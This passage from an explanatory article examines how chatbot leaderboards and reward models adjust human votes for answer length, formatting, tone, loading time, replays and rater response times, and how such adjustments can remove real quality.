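In the French experiment, Chen and colleagues found that replayed answers won 22% of decisive votes against new ones. If the models are otherwise equal, that is a deficit of about 220 points. (In the formula above, it makes *δ* about −1.27.)

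A site wouldn't replay every answer. If a tenth of a model's answers suffered this penalty against equal rivals, the model would win 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 22% = 47.2% of its votes, and its rating would fall by about 20 points. That can change the order near the top of a leaderboard. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which describes the ranking software that Arena released under its former name, includes an example based on 2025 votes in which the top ten models are only 63 points apart. Losing 20 points would have moved Grok 4 from third place to seventh.

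Replays can change the ranking when a site replays some models more often than others. If every model lost the same number of points, the ranking would stay the same. The penalty would be smaller on a site that counts ties, because the 22% covers only votes with a winner. To adjust for replays, the site has to record how it delivered each answer.

### Arena's style control

LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced style control in August 2024. It added terms for an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, Arena starts with the difference as a share of the total:

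$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

A 20-token difference divided by the two answers' combined length is about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

The ranking changed noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models, dropped below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Arena cited the precedent of length-controlled AlpacaEval, a 2024 benchmark that used an AI judge to compare answers. Maia Polo and colleagues explain that it adjusted for the judge's strong preference for long answers.

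LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the adjustment in April 2025. Length still had by far the largest effect (0.238), compared with 0.029 for headings, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold text. Between equal models, these effects give the longer answer about 56% of the votes and the answer with more headings less than 51%. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

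The results for tone show how hard it is to separate style from content. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. In LMArena's example of a very negative answer, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot bluntly calls the question nonsense. Voters may have preferred answers like this one because the answers were right.

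Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search leaderboard went back to showing rankings without style control by default in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. LMArena (2025) found that style effects in ordinary chat were fairly stable over time.

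In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had interrupted to show two competing answers. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias.

### Adjusting for loading time

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard whose ranking formula adjusts for differences in loading time as well as length and formatting. Users of Scale AI's chat application sometimes see a second model's answer beside the one from the model they are using, and both answers stream as the models write them.

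On Showdown, answers that took longer to load received more votes. Scale AI suggests that users may take a wait as a sign of deeper thought, but warns that other differences between the answers could explain the result. Chen and colleagues found no such gain when they used congestion to isolate the effect of waiting. The results may differ because slow answers on Showdown often have more reasoning behind them, while congestion makes people wait without improving the answer.

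The table shows how five models' ranks changed depending on which terms the formula included. Models can share a rank when their scores are too close to separate.

| Model | No adjustment | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
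| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 falls to seventh when the formula adjusts only for loading time, but to third when it adjusts for all three features. Long answers take longer to load, so a loading-time term used alone probably captures some of the effect of length. Every column uses the same votes, so an analyst's choice of terms can by itself move a model several places.

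Adjusting for loading time may also remove some of the credit a model deserves when taking longer improves its answers. Scale AI found that thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts, though such prompts were too rare to affect the overall ranking much.

### When adjustment removes real quality

The same objection applies to length. A longer answer might win because it includes a step the other one left out. Arena acknowledges this and gives the example of written-out reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. The diagram below shows the problem, with arrows pointing from causes to effects.

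```
habit ───► length ───► vote
             ▲           ▲
             │ (?)       │
             └─ content ─┘
```

Adjusting for length helps if length depends only on the model's habits. A wordy model then gains votes because its habits make its answers longer, and the length term removes that gain without affecting the credit for content.

Adjusting for length can do harm if answers with more content are also longer (the arrow marked with a question mark). The formula includes length but not content, so it attributes to length some of the votes that answers won for their content.

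Fully adjusting for length can make the ranking less accurate. Suppose each standard deviation of extra length raises an answer's score by 0.2 because voters like long answers, and by 0.3 because long answers contain more that is useful. The formula estimates a length effect of 0.5, the sum of the two. If model A's answers are one standard deviation longer than B's and fit this pattern, A deserves a lead of 0.3. Its lead is 0.5 without adjustment, which is 0.2 too high, and zero with full adjustment, which is 0.3 too low. Full adjustment brings the ranking closer to the truth only when voters' liking for length raises scores more than the extra useful content does.

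There is some evidence that an answer's length is linked to its content. When Hou and colleagues accounted for what the answers on SciArena contained, the effect of length on votes disappeared. Adjusting those votes for length alone would probably have denied some models credit for their content.

When a computer picks at random which answer to replay, the content can't influence the choice, so any difference in votes must come from the delivery. For style, a team can measure the effect on a randomized subset, like the 100 pairs in the rating protocol above, and apply that estimate to all its other votes. The team then doesn't have to estimate the effect from votes in which style and content are mixed. Arena said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting.

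Arena's adjustment for earlier replies from the same company is easier to defend than its adjustment for length. LMArena found that Gemini models did better when the earlier replies in a conversation came from other Gemini models, perhaps because they continue text in a familiar style more successfully. That advantage may be partly real, but a general ranking shouldn't reward it, because it depends on the conversation a model is placed in, whereas the model itself determines the length of its answers.

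### Separating quality from style in reward models

Developers can try to make a similar adjustment inside a reward model. One design splits the score in two:

$$\text{score} = q + s$$

Here *q* is meant to measure quality and *s* to measure style, such as length. During training, their sum must predict which answers raters chose, and a penalty discourages *q* from rising or falling with length. The developer then discards *s* and trains the chatbot on *q* alone, so that padding an answer no longer raises its reward.

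This design has the same weakness as the length term in a ranking. If better answers in the training data tend to be longer, forcing *q* to be unrelated to length also removes some real quality from *q*. Developers can avoid retraining by changing how a finished reward model scores answers, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* proposes for features such as bold text. They still have to decide which features don't belong in the score.

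*Reward Bias Substitution* warns that removing one feature can also push training towards other features. Preferences that reward models share with people, such as a preference for lists, should stay.

Maia Polo and colleagues make the same point about AI judges, and argue that analysts should correct a judge only where it differs from people. In their formula, a judge's score depends on the human score and on features of the answer:

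$$Z_{\text{judge}} = \beta Z_{\text{human}} + \gamma X$$

*Z* is a score that the analyst infers from the ratings, *β* shows how closely the judge follows people, and *X* is a feature such as length. *γ* measures only how much more or less weight the judge gives that feature than people do. If people give a list 0.3 extra points and a judge gives it 0.5, the judge's rating is 0.2 too high. Removing the judge's whole preference would make the rating 0.3 too low, a larger error. Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on six AI judges and found that it brought their ratings closer to people's.

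### How long raters take to decide

A vote shows which answer a rater preferred but not by how much. The time the rater took may help, because people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a standard psychological model in which a person collects noisy evidence about two options until it favours one of them strongly enough. On average,

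$$\frac{v}{a} = \frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average decision time}}$$

Here *v* is how strongly the person prefers option A, and *a* is how much evidence they need before deciding. A choice counts as 1 for A and −1 for B. The table gives the model's predictions when *a* is 1, with time measured relative to a choice between equally good options.

| Strength of preference (*v*) | How often the person chooses A | Average decision time |
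|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

As the strength of a preference rises from 2 to 3, the choices hardly change, but the decision time falls by almost a third. Decision times should therefore add the most information when preferences are strong, and Li and colleagues found this in simulations. They also built simulated users from three real datasets of choices and decision times. A program that used both to identify each user's favorite option made fewer mistakes than one that used choices alone.

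*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies the idea to AI training. It proves that a system can't always adapt to a new kind of rater from choices alone, but can if it also has decision times. The proof assumes that raters decide as the psychological model describes.

Results with real preference labels have been disappointing. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to treat a rater's quicker choices as stronger preferences. With simulated response times, the method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% as much data. Response times did not help on MultiPref, a collection of labels from 227 crowd workers, even though the method compared each worker's times only with that worker's other times and grouped the comparisons by text length. The workers also had to give reasons and other ratings for each pair, which may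 have obscured how long the choice itself took.

Agreement between raters worked better. MultiPref has four labels for each pair, and treating agreement as a sign of a strong preference raised scores on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3 percentage points. But this can't correct a mistake that raters share. If all four miss the same confidently worded error, their agreement makes the wrong preference look strong.

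### How fluent text could corrupt decision times

The time a site records includes reading as well as deciding. Li and colleagues assume that each person takes a constant time to perceive the options before weighing them. This may be reasonable for a choice between two snacks, but reading two long answers can take much longer than choosing between them.

Suppose a rater usually needs 100 seconds to read two answers and 5 seconds to choose between them. An analyst who subtracts the usual reading time from the total of 105 seconds gets the right decision time. If two polished answers are easier to read and take only 97 seconds, the total is 102 and the analyst gets 2 seconds instead of 5. The preference then looks two and a half times as strong as it is. A reward model trained on such times could learn to exaggerate differences between polished answers.

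Careful checking could cause the opposite error. If a rater spends two minutes looking up a citation, finds that it is fake and firmly rejects the answer, the long response time would make the preference seem weak. Nobody seems to have measured how large either error is with AI answers.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) offers a method in which small errors in predicting response times do not bias the learned rewards. That should help with imprecise estimates, but it can't help much if polish changes what a short response time means. Li and colleagues suggest tracking raters' eyes to detect when they are paying attention. Eye tracking wouldn't fully separate reading from deciding, because people often start to prefer one answer before they have finished reading both.
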